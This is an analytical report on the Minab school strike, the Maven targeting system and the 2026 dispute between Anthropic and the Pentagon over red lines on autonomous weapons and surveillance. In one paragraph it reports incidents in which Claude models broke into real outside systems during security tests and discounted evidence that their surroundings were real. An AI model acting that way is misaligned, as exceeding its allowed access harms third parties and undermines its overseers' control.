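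The intelligence was about nine years out of date. Builders had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and had been visible online for years. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. American records still labelled the site a Guard facility when the war began.

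The military may have missed other opportunities besides the analyst's note. According to Sgourdou (2026) of HuffPost Greece, CNN reported in July that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database. If so, the military had reason to doubt its records in general, even if nobody in the targeting process knew about this particular school.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon had lost most of the staff who looked for such problems. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Bloomberg found that the Pentagon had cut its civilian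 harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff assessed the Minab site before the strike.

One specialist working around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each of the first day's 1,000 targets. Ten specialists sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes for each. They could also have worked through the list in the weeks before the war, starting with the oldest records, and a football pitch on a recent satellite image would not have taken long to find.

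### How much of the blame belongs to AI?

According to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the Maven Smart System recommended the school site as a target for the first day. It also cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and some people at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't.

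Palantir disputes that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying "intelligence deficiencies". By these two accounts, some officers thought the software was checking the records, while the company thought that was the military's job. Several people could then have handled the strike without any of them asking whether the building was still what the database listed it as.

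The error could have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers relied on old maps and databases that did not show the embassy at its current address. At Minab, too, people had put the false label in the database before Maven used it. An officer reading the same record on paper would also have seen the site listed as a Guard facility.

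This makes AI a contributing cause at most, but not necessarily a minor one. Maven probably let the staff handle a longer list in less time, and it made some of them confident that the software had checked the records. An officer who thinks the software has checked a record is less likely to ask for a new photograph than one who knows that nobody has checked it. The experiment with aircraft did not test this form of automation bias, in which the staff trusted Maven to do a check it may never have done.

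Claude's part in the strike, if it had one, is unknown. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. It also said that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Claude could have summarised a report about the compound, or had nothing to do with it. Either way, Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons would not have covered a strike that a person approved.

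After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people have missed. The change shows that such software can do more than produce target lists faster, though it is not an admission of fault. A program that compared every target record with the latest satellite images might well have identified the school, and it would not be affected by fatigue on the first day of a war. It could also make the original problem worse if officers came to assume that it caught every error.

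### The UN mission's findings

On 17 September, news agencies reported that the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States carried out the Minab strike and that the strike was a war crime. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) describes the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The United States denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. The same report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters.

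According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the United States had targeted the school building itself, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the naval base had hit it by accident. This finding does not mean that anyone meant to kill children, since an attacker can aim at a building while being wrong about what it is. That possibility also fits Bloomberg's account of the old label.

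Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's view that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. An early version of the Reuters report claimed that American intelligence had placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) corrects this and refers instead to the school's closeness to the Guard's naval complex.

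Whether the strike was reckless depends on what its planners and commanders knew. If the 2019 correction never reached the people who planned it, they may have been ignorant rather than reckless about this school. But if commanders had heard that the database was full of old entries and attacked without checking them, they knowingly took a risk, even if they didn't know which entries were out of date. CNN's report of ignored warnings supports the charge of recklessness, though the public doesn't yet know what the warnings said or who received them.

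International courts also differ on whether recklessness is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for deliberate attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The mission is not a court, and its "reasonable grounds" standard is lower than the proof needed for a conviction.

Its evidence also had limits. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the report drew on interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, video, expert information and 75 documents from Iran's government, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The investigators could not enter Iran, and much of this evidence concerned the crackdown on protesters. They could establish what the missiles hit and what the building looked like from above, but they were much less able to learn what an American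 officer saw on a screen. Reuters, Anzalone and Global Issues all summarise the findings on Minab without mentioning AI.

The Pentagon has that information. Its investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress have asked Hegseth what role AI plays in choosing targets. On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked him to say by 26 October when the report would be published. Two days after Crow's request, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a date.

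If Bloomberg's sources are right, the officer who approved the strike believed the target was a military building and never decided to attack a school. The building had stopped being military about nine years earlier, but nothing in the approval process revealed that. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check something other than the old record.

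## What did Anthropic's two red lines forbid, and why did the Pentagon refuse them?

Anthropic's two red lines forbade using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. They would still have allowed nearly everything the military is known to have done with Claude, including work on targets that an officer then approves. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in either forbidden use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon refused the terms anyway, mainly because it did not accept that a supplier could restrict the military more than the law does.

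### What the lines covered

Anthropic worded its red line on weapons in more than one way. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that remove people from the loop "entirely" and automate both choosing and attacking targets. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the San Francisco lawsuit, uses the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare".

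Amodei's definition seems narrower than the Pentagon's, which also covers supervised weapons such as the Phalanx gun. A sailor can stop the Phalanx, so it does not take humans out of the loop "entirely", and the red line might not have applied to it.

The red line on surveillance protected only Americans. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and for counterintelligence (catching other countries' spies). He did not say how much surveillance counts as "mass", and Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column on the legal site Lawfare, points out that "mass surveillance" is not a legal term. A camera that films everyone who walks up to the Pentagon's door and matches their faces against those of known terrorists is a kind of mass surveillance, and it is legal.

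According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the military's version of the usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The court's list does not mention targeting. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told Pirate Wires (2026) that the terms he inherited in August 2025 were 25 pages long and prohibited using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes.

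If Michael described those terms correctly, Anthropic later gave up the ban on planning strikes. Its 27 February *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* supports "all lawful uses of AI for national security" apart from the two exceptions. Under that position, the military could have used Claude to suggest and rank targets as long as a person made the choice.

### A limit that existed only in the contract

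Anthropic depended on the Pentagon to keep to the terms because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model in service. A Claude model stays the same after delivery until the customer replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous drone on a classified network, the software would not have alerted Anthropic, which would probably have found out only through a leak or from the Pentagon.

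Anthropic's real leverage was over future models. If it believed the Pentagon had broken the contract, it could decline to provide the next version, which the Pentagon badly wanted. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January calls for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Anthropic could therefore have caused the Pentagon trouble over several months, but it could not have stopped an operation already under way.

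### Why Anthropic thought Claude unfit for autonomous weapons

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them, but he did not oppose such weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. In an interview broadcast by WBUR (2026), he said the models had a "basic unpredictability" that nobody had solved. He also argued that fully autonomous weapons, without proper oversight, could not match the judgement of trained soldiers. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but by his account it did not accept.

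In a long email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei presented the limits as advice based on Anthropic's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He wrote that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

Even a small error rate can make a weapon unacceptable when most of the objects it detects are civilian. Suppose a drone monitors a road where one vehicle in 100 is military, and its software classifies 99 percent of vehicles of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are military, and the software identifies 99 of them. It also mistakes 99 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles for military ones. If the drone attacked every vehicle classified as military, half of the vehicles it attacked would be civilian. An analyst who checked those 198 vehicles before an attack could catch many of the mistakes.

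Missile defence is different because few things that approach a country at several times the speed of sound are civilian, and shooting at a decoy wastes an interceptor but seldom kills anyone. A person may also not have time to help. Anthropic could therefore, without contradicting itself, allow Claude to help shoot down missiles but not to hunt for people or trucks.

Anthropic gave no measured failure rate to support its claim about reliability. It said in its complaint that it "has never tested Claude for those uses", meaning autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. This is a good reason for a manufacturer not to vouch for its product, but it does not show how badly Claude would perform. The Pentagon could reasonably have proposed testing Claude to find out, and Amodei's offer of joint research suggests he would have agreed.

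In a nuclear war game at King's College London, versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all quickly favoured launching warheads, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. That is worrying in an adviser, but the game tested strategic decisions, not whether a model can distinguish an armed man from a farmer. The tests of Maven in which software recognised objects less accurately than people did are closer to targeting, but they measured computer vision, a different kind of software from language models.

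Later incidents further supported Amodei's point about unpredictability. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model controlling a weapon could make a similar mistake if the battlefield no longer matched its instructions.

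Officers approved the strike on the Minab school, so human judgement is no guarantee against terrible errors. A model could be imperfect and still do better than tired staff working from old records. But nobody has publicly shown that Claude would, and a mistake in its judgement could recur in every drone that used the same model.

### Surveillance that the law allows

The Pentagon's proposed term, "any lawful use", already excluded illegal surveillance. Anthropic's red line on mass surveillance therefore added a restriction only where such surveillance was legal, and Amodei argued that much of it was. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little by itself, but AI can combine them into what Amodei called "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

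For example, one company might sell the location history of a phone that spends every night at the same address, most Fridays at a mosque and one afternoon at a protest. A property register gives the name of the person who lives at that address. If each profile took an analyst a day, it would be practical to profile a few suspects, but profiling a million people would take about 4,000 analysts a year. A language model could do most of that work, removing a practical limit that protected people even where the law did not. Stuart Russell similarly feared that software would remove the need for thousands of drone pilots.

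Amodei also gave Michael a more technical reason, writing that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, an agent told to investigate one foreign suspect could also gather data about the suspect's American relatives.

Michael told Pirate Wires that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet "at mass scale", and he found it absurd that they should forbid the Pentagon to do the same. He said domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's business, because the Pentagon was not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, and that it did not want to intrude on people's privacy.

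The charge of hypocrisy has some force, because AI companies have collected enormous amounts of material about people who never agreed to it. But a government, unlike a company, can use a profile to detain or prosecute someone. The assurance about the Pentagon's intentions is weaker than a contract because it doesn't bind Michael's successors. Pirate Wires reports that the Pentagon already uses commercially obtained data to adapt its AI and build better intelligence profiles. It describes this work as studying how people generally behave, which is less alarming than keeping files on individuals but relies on the same kind of data.

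Wittes supported Anthropic's lawsuit but thought this line needed a better definition. He considered tying it to programmes that Congress has authorised, such as those under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect the communications of particular foreigners abroad. He rejected the idea because that law mostly concerns communications and would miss satellite images, bank records and a DNA database, for example. He proposed instead to bar Claude from covertly acquiring bulk data on large numbers of Americans without a warrant or similar legal process. The government could still use Claude to analyse data it had already obtained.

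Wittes's definition is clearer than Anthropic's, but it would leave out much of what worried Amodei. In Amodei's example, buying the records is legal and needs no AI. The danger comes when a model combines them, which Wittes would allow. Anthropic would have had to accept a vaguer definition or give up its main example.

### The Pentagon's case

The Department of War (2026) set out its general approach in Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January, six weeks before the ultimatum. Hegseth described military AI as a race, wrote that "speed wins", and told senior leaders to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model's behaviour does not fully match what people want from it. Amodei's argument about reliability was largely about imperfect alignment, so Hegseth had in effect answered it before the public quarrel began. The memorandum does not explain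 how he weighed the two risks.

The same document required the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was pressing four leading laboratories, not only Anthropic, to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations.

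The rule rested on an argument about authority. Commanders answer to an elected president and to Congress, which passes the laws, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Parnell wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). Michael compared Claude to an aeroplane. Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the air force where it may fly the planes it has bought, and he saw no reason for Anthropic to set such limits on Claude.

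The Pentagon also had a practical objection. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", a Pentagon official told Semafor. Michael said he had spent three months describing possible emergencies to Anthropic, one at a time. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base full of sleeping soldiers, and only an automated laser can react in time. Anthropic agreed to an exception for that case. But Michael could not list every exception that a department of three million people might need, and he thought it dangerous to discover a missing one during an attack.

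In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, a blog post that sides with Michael, CDR Salamander (2026) recalls planning operations at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, where each country put its own restrictions on its troops. A district might have 2,500 soldiers, but planners could send only 100 of them into combat. A restriction that looks small in a contract can likewise take up a lot of a planner's time, especially if each supplier imposes its own.

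The Pentagon did accept a limit on AI's role in nuclear weapons decisions. It told The Washington Post that a human would remain in the loop on all decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that it was not considering any policy to hand those decisions to AI. It held that the government should be the one to make and change such rules.

This argument is serious, and it applies most strongly to surveillance. A democracy should not normally depend on a company to decide which legal government activities are too intrusive. Amodei answered that the law had not "caught up" and that, for now, AI companies could see the technology's effects before anyone else. That may well be true, but it is a better reason to advise Congress than to make rules in its place. Lawfare, as quoted by Semafor, criticised both sides, arguing that Congress should be setting the terms and that a defence secretary and a chief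 executive should not be haggling over them.

The argument is weaker when applied to reliability. An aircraft maker doesn't choose where the air force flies, but it does state how much weight a plane can carry and how fast it can safely fly. Amodei's line on autonomous weapons was similar, though Anthropic wanted a contractual ban rather than a warning. The Pentagon's authority over military decisions also doesn't entitle it to a particular product. It could have rejected the terms and bought a different model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

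The word "lawful" also gives the Pentagon wide discretion. No American statute raised in the dispute bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, which it can revise. Michael pointed to the many rules and safety tests that already bind the military, but Hegseth's January memorandum set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear whether the board could waive any of the directive's safeguards.

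### Did the Pentagon want autonomous weapons?

Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, but a week later Michael told Pirate Wires that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would need automation. Some of its interceptors would be in orbit, with about 90 seconds to hit a missile travelling at more than five times the speed of sound. AI might have to distinguish the warhead from decoys and choose a weapon. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Parnell may have meant only weapons that hunt people, but he did not say so.

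Wittes suspected that the quarrel over autonomous weapons was largely or entirely hypothetical, because Anthropic accepted research on them and the military had none it wanted to run on Claude. He overstated his case in writing that the military does not use fully autonomous weapons, since Phalanx can already fire by itself. But no publicly known weapon runs on Claude, so his conclusion is probably right for early 2026.

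It may not stay right for long. One of the seven projects in Hegseth's memorandum, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The memorandum does not specify at which steps a person must approve the agents' work. If nobody had to approve the choice of target, the project would cross Anthropic's line.

Both positions are weaker because the dispute was hypothetical. If the Pentagon had no plans to cross either line, accepting them would have barely limited it in the short run. Anthropic risked losing a large customer over a use that might not have arisen before the two-year agreement ended. Each seems to have cared most about the precedent. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons under President Biden, told the Post that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable vendor, and that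 Anthropic worried about misuse of its technology.

### The argument about the missile

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported on a meeting between Michael and Amodei on 4 December 2025. Michael asked whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

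Michael has told the story several times since. In the Pirate Wires version, the Pentagon has 90 seconds to act, and Anthropic's side says "just call me every time something happens". He said that 20 people in the room could confirm it. On a podcast that CDR Salamander transcribed in August, the missile is Chinese and there are two minutes to destroy it from space. A defence official gave The Washington Post another version, with an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. In his sworn declaration, Michael said less dramatically that Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call "in real time" for permission to make an exception to a red line.

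Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also made a sworn declaration. According to AIChief, she denied that she or any other employee had said during the negotiations that the company wanted a role in approving military operations.

The details of Michael's story vary, but the phone call is in every version. Somebody at the meeting may well have suggested a call to handle cases the contract did not cover. That would not mean Anthropic wanted to approve operations, so Heck's denial could also be true. The two sides may also have been discussing different documents. Michael complained on the podcast that the contract he inherited did not allow AI to defend against a missile attack, while Anthropic's denial was about the new terms it had proposed.

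The two sides had little left to dispute on missile defence itself. Michael acknowledged to Pirate Wires that Anthropic had been amenable to automation for Golden Dome, and Amodei told Hegseth in February that Claude could be used to automate missile defence. The harder problem was an emergency that neither side had thought of. Michael was right that calling Anthropic would be unworkable if commanders had only 90 seconds. But Anthropic had no technical means of making commanders wait for an answer, so they could have used Claude first and argued about the contract later.

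### Michael's memorandum and the last emails

In his memorandum of 2 March, which justified the supply chain risk designation, Michael presented these complaints as a security risk. He wrote that the risk grew in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", then became hostile in the press, and finally questioned the use of its technology during an active operation. He also warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that the model might "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that it could contain hidden backdoors.

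The memorandum's technical warnings fit poorly with how Claude works. A delivered model does not drift, because nobody adds data to it, and the Pentagon can test a replacement before using it. By August, the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors. A supplier could in theory hide a flaw before delivery that tests might miss, but that applies to every company that sells large language models. The rest of Michael's case was mostly about Anthropic's behaviour in the negotiations.

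The emails between Amodei and Michael became public on 30 June through one of the lawsuits. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concluded that the dispute was really over whether an AI laboratory could bar the military from particular uses, rather than over access to Claude. Much of the correspondence was about wording. Amodei wrote in a 15 February email that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

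The wording determined whether the limits would bind the Pentagon. On 26 February, Anthropic said that the Pentagon's latest proposal looked like a compromise but included "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". For example, a clause banning autonomous weapons except where the Pentagon considered them appropriate would not stop the Pentagon from using them. Anthropic's description suggests that the Pentagon was willing to put some form of the limits in writing if it kept the final say.

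Michael was still negotiating after he had written the security memorandum describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. In his email of 4 March he thanked Amodei for sending a draft quickly and said he had reviewed it with the Pentagon's lawyers. He thought the two sides were "very close here", and hoped the attached language would work because he was "running out of time". The next day Anthropic said that recent talks had been productive and had covered ways to serve the Pentagon within the two exceptions. Michael could have been too optimistic, since the last few words of a contract are often the hardest to settle, but he evidently thought an agreement was still possible.

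### Were the lines too narrow?

Some critics thought Anthropic had asked for too little. On 13 March, four human rights and technology groups filed a brief supporting neither side in the San Francisco case. According to Tech Justice Law's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), they argued that the line on fully autonomous warfare overlooks the danger to civilians from the military's "semi-autonomous AI".

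Anthropic's own argument about reliability partly supports them. If Claude is too unpredictable to choose a target, it can also write a misleading summary for the officer who does. Amodei would presumably reply that the officer can catch the error. That holds when officers have the time and information to check, but at Minab they approved a record about nine years out of date. A stricter red line could have required a person to examine recent evidence about each target before an attack.

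Anthropic may have considered a broader restriction. In a January report quoted by Pirate Wires, Reuters said the company's representatives had raised concerns that its tools could "assist weapons targeting without sufficient human oversight". That concern is broader than the final red line, because oversight can be insufficient even when a human formally approves a strike. The company may have narrowed its demands to reach a deal, or Reuters' sources may have described them loosely.

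A stricter line would also have strengthened the Pentagon's objection, because telling officers how carefully to check their targets is much closer to running military operations than banning one type of weapon is. Anthropic could not have monitored whether officers complied. Amodei had also accepted in his February statement that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and a rule about target reviews would have been hard to reconcile with that.

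The surveillance line has a similar gap. Purchased records reveal as much about a person in Lagos as about one in Chicago, but the red line protects only the person in Chicago. Amodei would probably argue that a government that spies on its own citizens is particularly dangerous, since it can use what it learns against voters, journalists and political opponents. Foreign intelligence is also an ordinary job of any state. These reasons explain why a company worried about American democracy would start with domestic surveillance, but they do little for the privacy of foreigners, who make up most of the world's population and cannot vote for the government that is watching them.

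### The lines applied to particular uses

The table applies the two lines as Anthropic described them in public. The draft contracts may have been more precise.

| Use of Claude | Would the red lines have forbidden it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the raid that captured Maduro | No, on what is publicly known | It was a foreign operation, and no account mentions an autonomous weapon |
| Ranking targets in Iran for an officer to approve | No | A person selected the target |
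| Choosing targets for a drone that attacks with no human involved | Yes | It matches Amodei's definition |
| Choosing targets for a drone while an operator watches and can stop it | Unclear | A human is still on the loop |
| Shooting down incoming missiles automatically | No | Anthropic says its drafts allowed it |
| Profiling millions of Americans from purchased records | Yes | Amodei gave this as his example |
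| Profiling millions of foreigners from purchased records | No | The line covers only Americans |

The Pentagon's own paperwork is consistent with the table on Venezuela. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had implied the raid might violate its terms. But in his memorandum, which does not name the operation, he wrote that the use Anthropic questioned was "clearly permitted" under the company's existing contract with the Pentagon's main contractor. If that contract still included the ban on planning strikes that he complained about, either Claude did something other than plan strikes during the raid, or Michael read the ban differently in March.

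The red lines would not have affected the campaign in Iran, even in the account that gives Claude the largest role, where Maven and Claude suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. The relevant line required a human to take part but set no standard for how well they did the job, so an officer could have approved the whole list after a quick glance without crossing it. By July, Amodei had publicly questioned the military's use of his models, but according to Constantin he was still defending the same two limits.

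A drone that picks its own targets is the clearest case for the autonomy line, but whether the line applies depends on what Claude does. If Claude examines the camera images and chooses whom to attack, Anthropic's terms forbid it. If Claude only helped an engineer write the drone's recognition software, the terms are less clear. Anthropic says in its complaint that it would not be confident in Claude if the military used it "to support" lethal autonomous warfare, which could include programming. Amodei objects in his statement to models that "power" the weapons, which suggests that the ban applies only if Claude is running the drone. Small drones usually carry their own compact software, so engineers are more likely to use Claude to write that software than to run Claude on board.

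## What happened to the limits after the refusal?

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with companies that accepted lawful use as the general rule. OpenAI and Google kept some wording about autonomous weapons and surveillance, but most of it leaves the final decision to the Pentagon. In court, Anthropic won in San Francisco in August and lost in Washington in September, so one of the two supply chain risk designations is still in force.

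### Who took over the classified work

By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection AI and SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly provide cloud computing, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Reflection is a start-up working on models that customers can download and run themselves. The closest substitutes for Claude came from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February.

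The order of 5 March gave Pentagon components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In September, the Pentagon said 90 percent of its classified AI work had left Anthropic. In February, Claude had been the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. The refusal therefore caused the Pentagon months of work but did not keep language models out of classified military work, much as Small Wars Journal had predicted in April.

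On 7 April Anthropic announced a programme to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos around that time. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a security risk a month earlier.

Some employees of the companies that replaced Anthropic objected. In March, OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the Washington case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, hundreds of Google workers asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work. Protest had helped end Google's work on Project Maven in 2018, but this time OpenAI and Google kept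 their agreements.

### What OpenAI's contract added to the law

OpenAI published part of its contract on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. The text allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

That last condition greatly weakens the clause, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to choose each target. If the Pentagon approved an autonomous weapon under the directive, the clause would not obviously stop OpenAI's model from directing it, whereas Anthropic's limit would have ruled out that use.

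OpenAI argued that its contract also fixes the rules at signing, because it cites the 2023 version of the directive. If this is right, and if the Pentagon loosens the directive in the revision that Trump ordered in June, the new version would apply to other suppliers while OpenAI's models stayed under the old one. But "Department policy" could also mean the policy in force at any given time, and the Pentagon would presumably prefer that reading.

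OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days. The first version mostly listed existing laws and barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, which could still permit monitoring under some constraint. After criticism, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had rushed the deal. On 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a further agreement.

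The revised wording restricts more than the law does, because the government can legally buy much of that data. It covers Amodei's main example, profiles built from purchased records. It is weaker when an investigation of a foreigner also collects data about Americans, because the Pentagon could say the collection was unintentional.

OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and have security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic had no comparable view of what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. Running only in the cloud would keep OpenAI's models off the drones, but they could still choose targets for drones that stay connected. In the internal post that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", according to the court's account. He was writing about a competitor hours after losing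 a customer to it. Nobody outside the two companies and the Pentagon can test how well the controls work.

### Google's terms

Under Google's agreement, as The Information reported it in April, Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The agreement specifically mentions target selection. On its face, this limit is broader than Anthropic's, since a careless review of a target list might count as inadequate oversight.

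But the same agreement reportedly gives Google no right to control or veto lawful government decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The word "appropriate" also comes from the directive, and it is flexible. If the Pentagon thought a quick glance was appropriate, Google could disagree but could not use the contract to insist on more. So the clause adds little to existing law and policy beyond stating what the two sides expect.

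In September, The Intercept reported on contracts it had obtained, under the headline "AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal". A supplier that works closely with military users may learn more about how they use its model than Anthropic ever knew, but this does not give it a right to refuse a use.

### Was Anthropic the only company with meaningful limits?

The Verge's statement that only Anthropic set meaningful limits is mostly right about weapons. A limit is meaningful if it forbids a use that the law allows and the customer cannot decide when it applies. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons meets that test, while the known terms of OpenAI and Google do not, though OpenAI's might if its contract does preserve the 2023 directive.

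The statement is less fair about surveillance. By late May, when the article appeared, OpenAI's revised terms had covered purchased data for almost three months. They were narrower than Anthropic's limit in some ways, but they explicitly mentioned the practice that worried Amodei most, which Anthropic's public phrase "mass surveillance" did not. OpenAI also got the Pentagon to sign them. Since the Pentagon is leaving its contract with Anthropic, OpenAI's slightly weaker limit may protect more people.

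Oddly, the Pentagon accepted this wording from OpenAI days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on a similar limit. The reason may be that OpenAI first accepted "all lawful purposes" and presented its limits as a description of lawful use, or that the Pentagon badly needed a replacement by then. Anthropic's supporters said the Pentagon had punished the company for its public criticism, and whether that was true became the central question in one of Anthropic's lawsuits.

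### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth used two separate laws against Anthropic, and they define a supply chain risk differently. In March, Lawfare identified only one publicly reported case under either law, from September 2025.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
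| Contracts the law can affect | The Pentagon's, for national security systems | Potentially those of all federal agencies |
| Court that reviewed it | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

The important words are "adversary" and "subvert" in the first law and "any person" and "manipulate" in the second. A company that openly refuses to let its product fire weapons is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system. It is less clear whether such a company is a person manipulating a product, and the judges in Washington disagreed about that.

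### The injunction of 26 March

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, gave Anthropic an early win. While the case continued, her *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and also covered Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. It restored the situation as of the morning of 27 February. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still switch to other suppliers by ordinary means.

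Her accompanying opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, used everyday examples to show how far the measures went. Trump's order would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and Hegseth's would have barred a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude from being a defence contractor. She wrote that no domestic company had ever received the section 3252 label. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*, a law firm's commentary, notes that she also called Trump's directive a "permanent debarment" (a lasting exclusion from government contracts) with no process before or after it.

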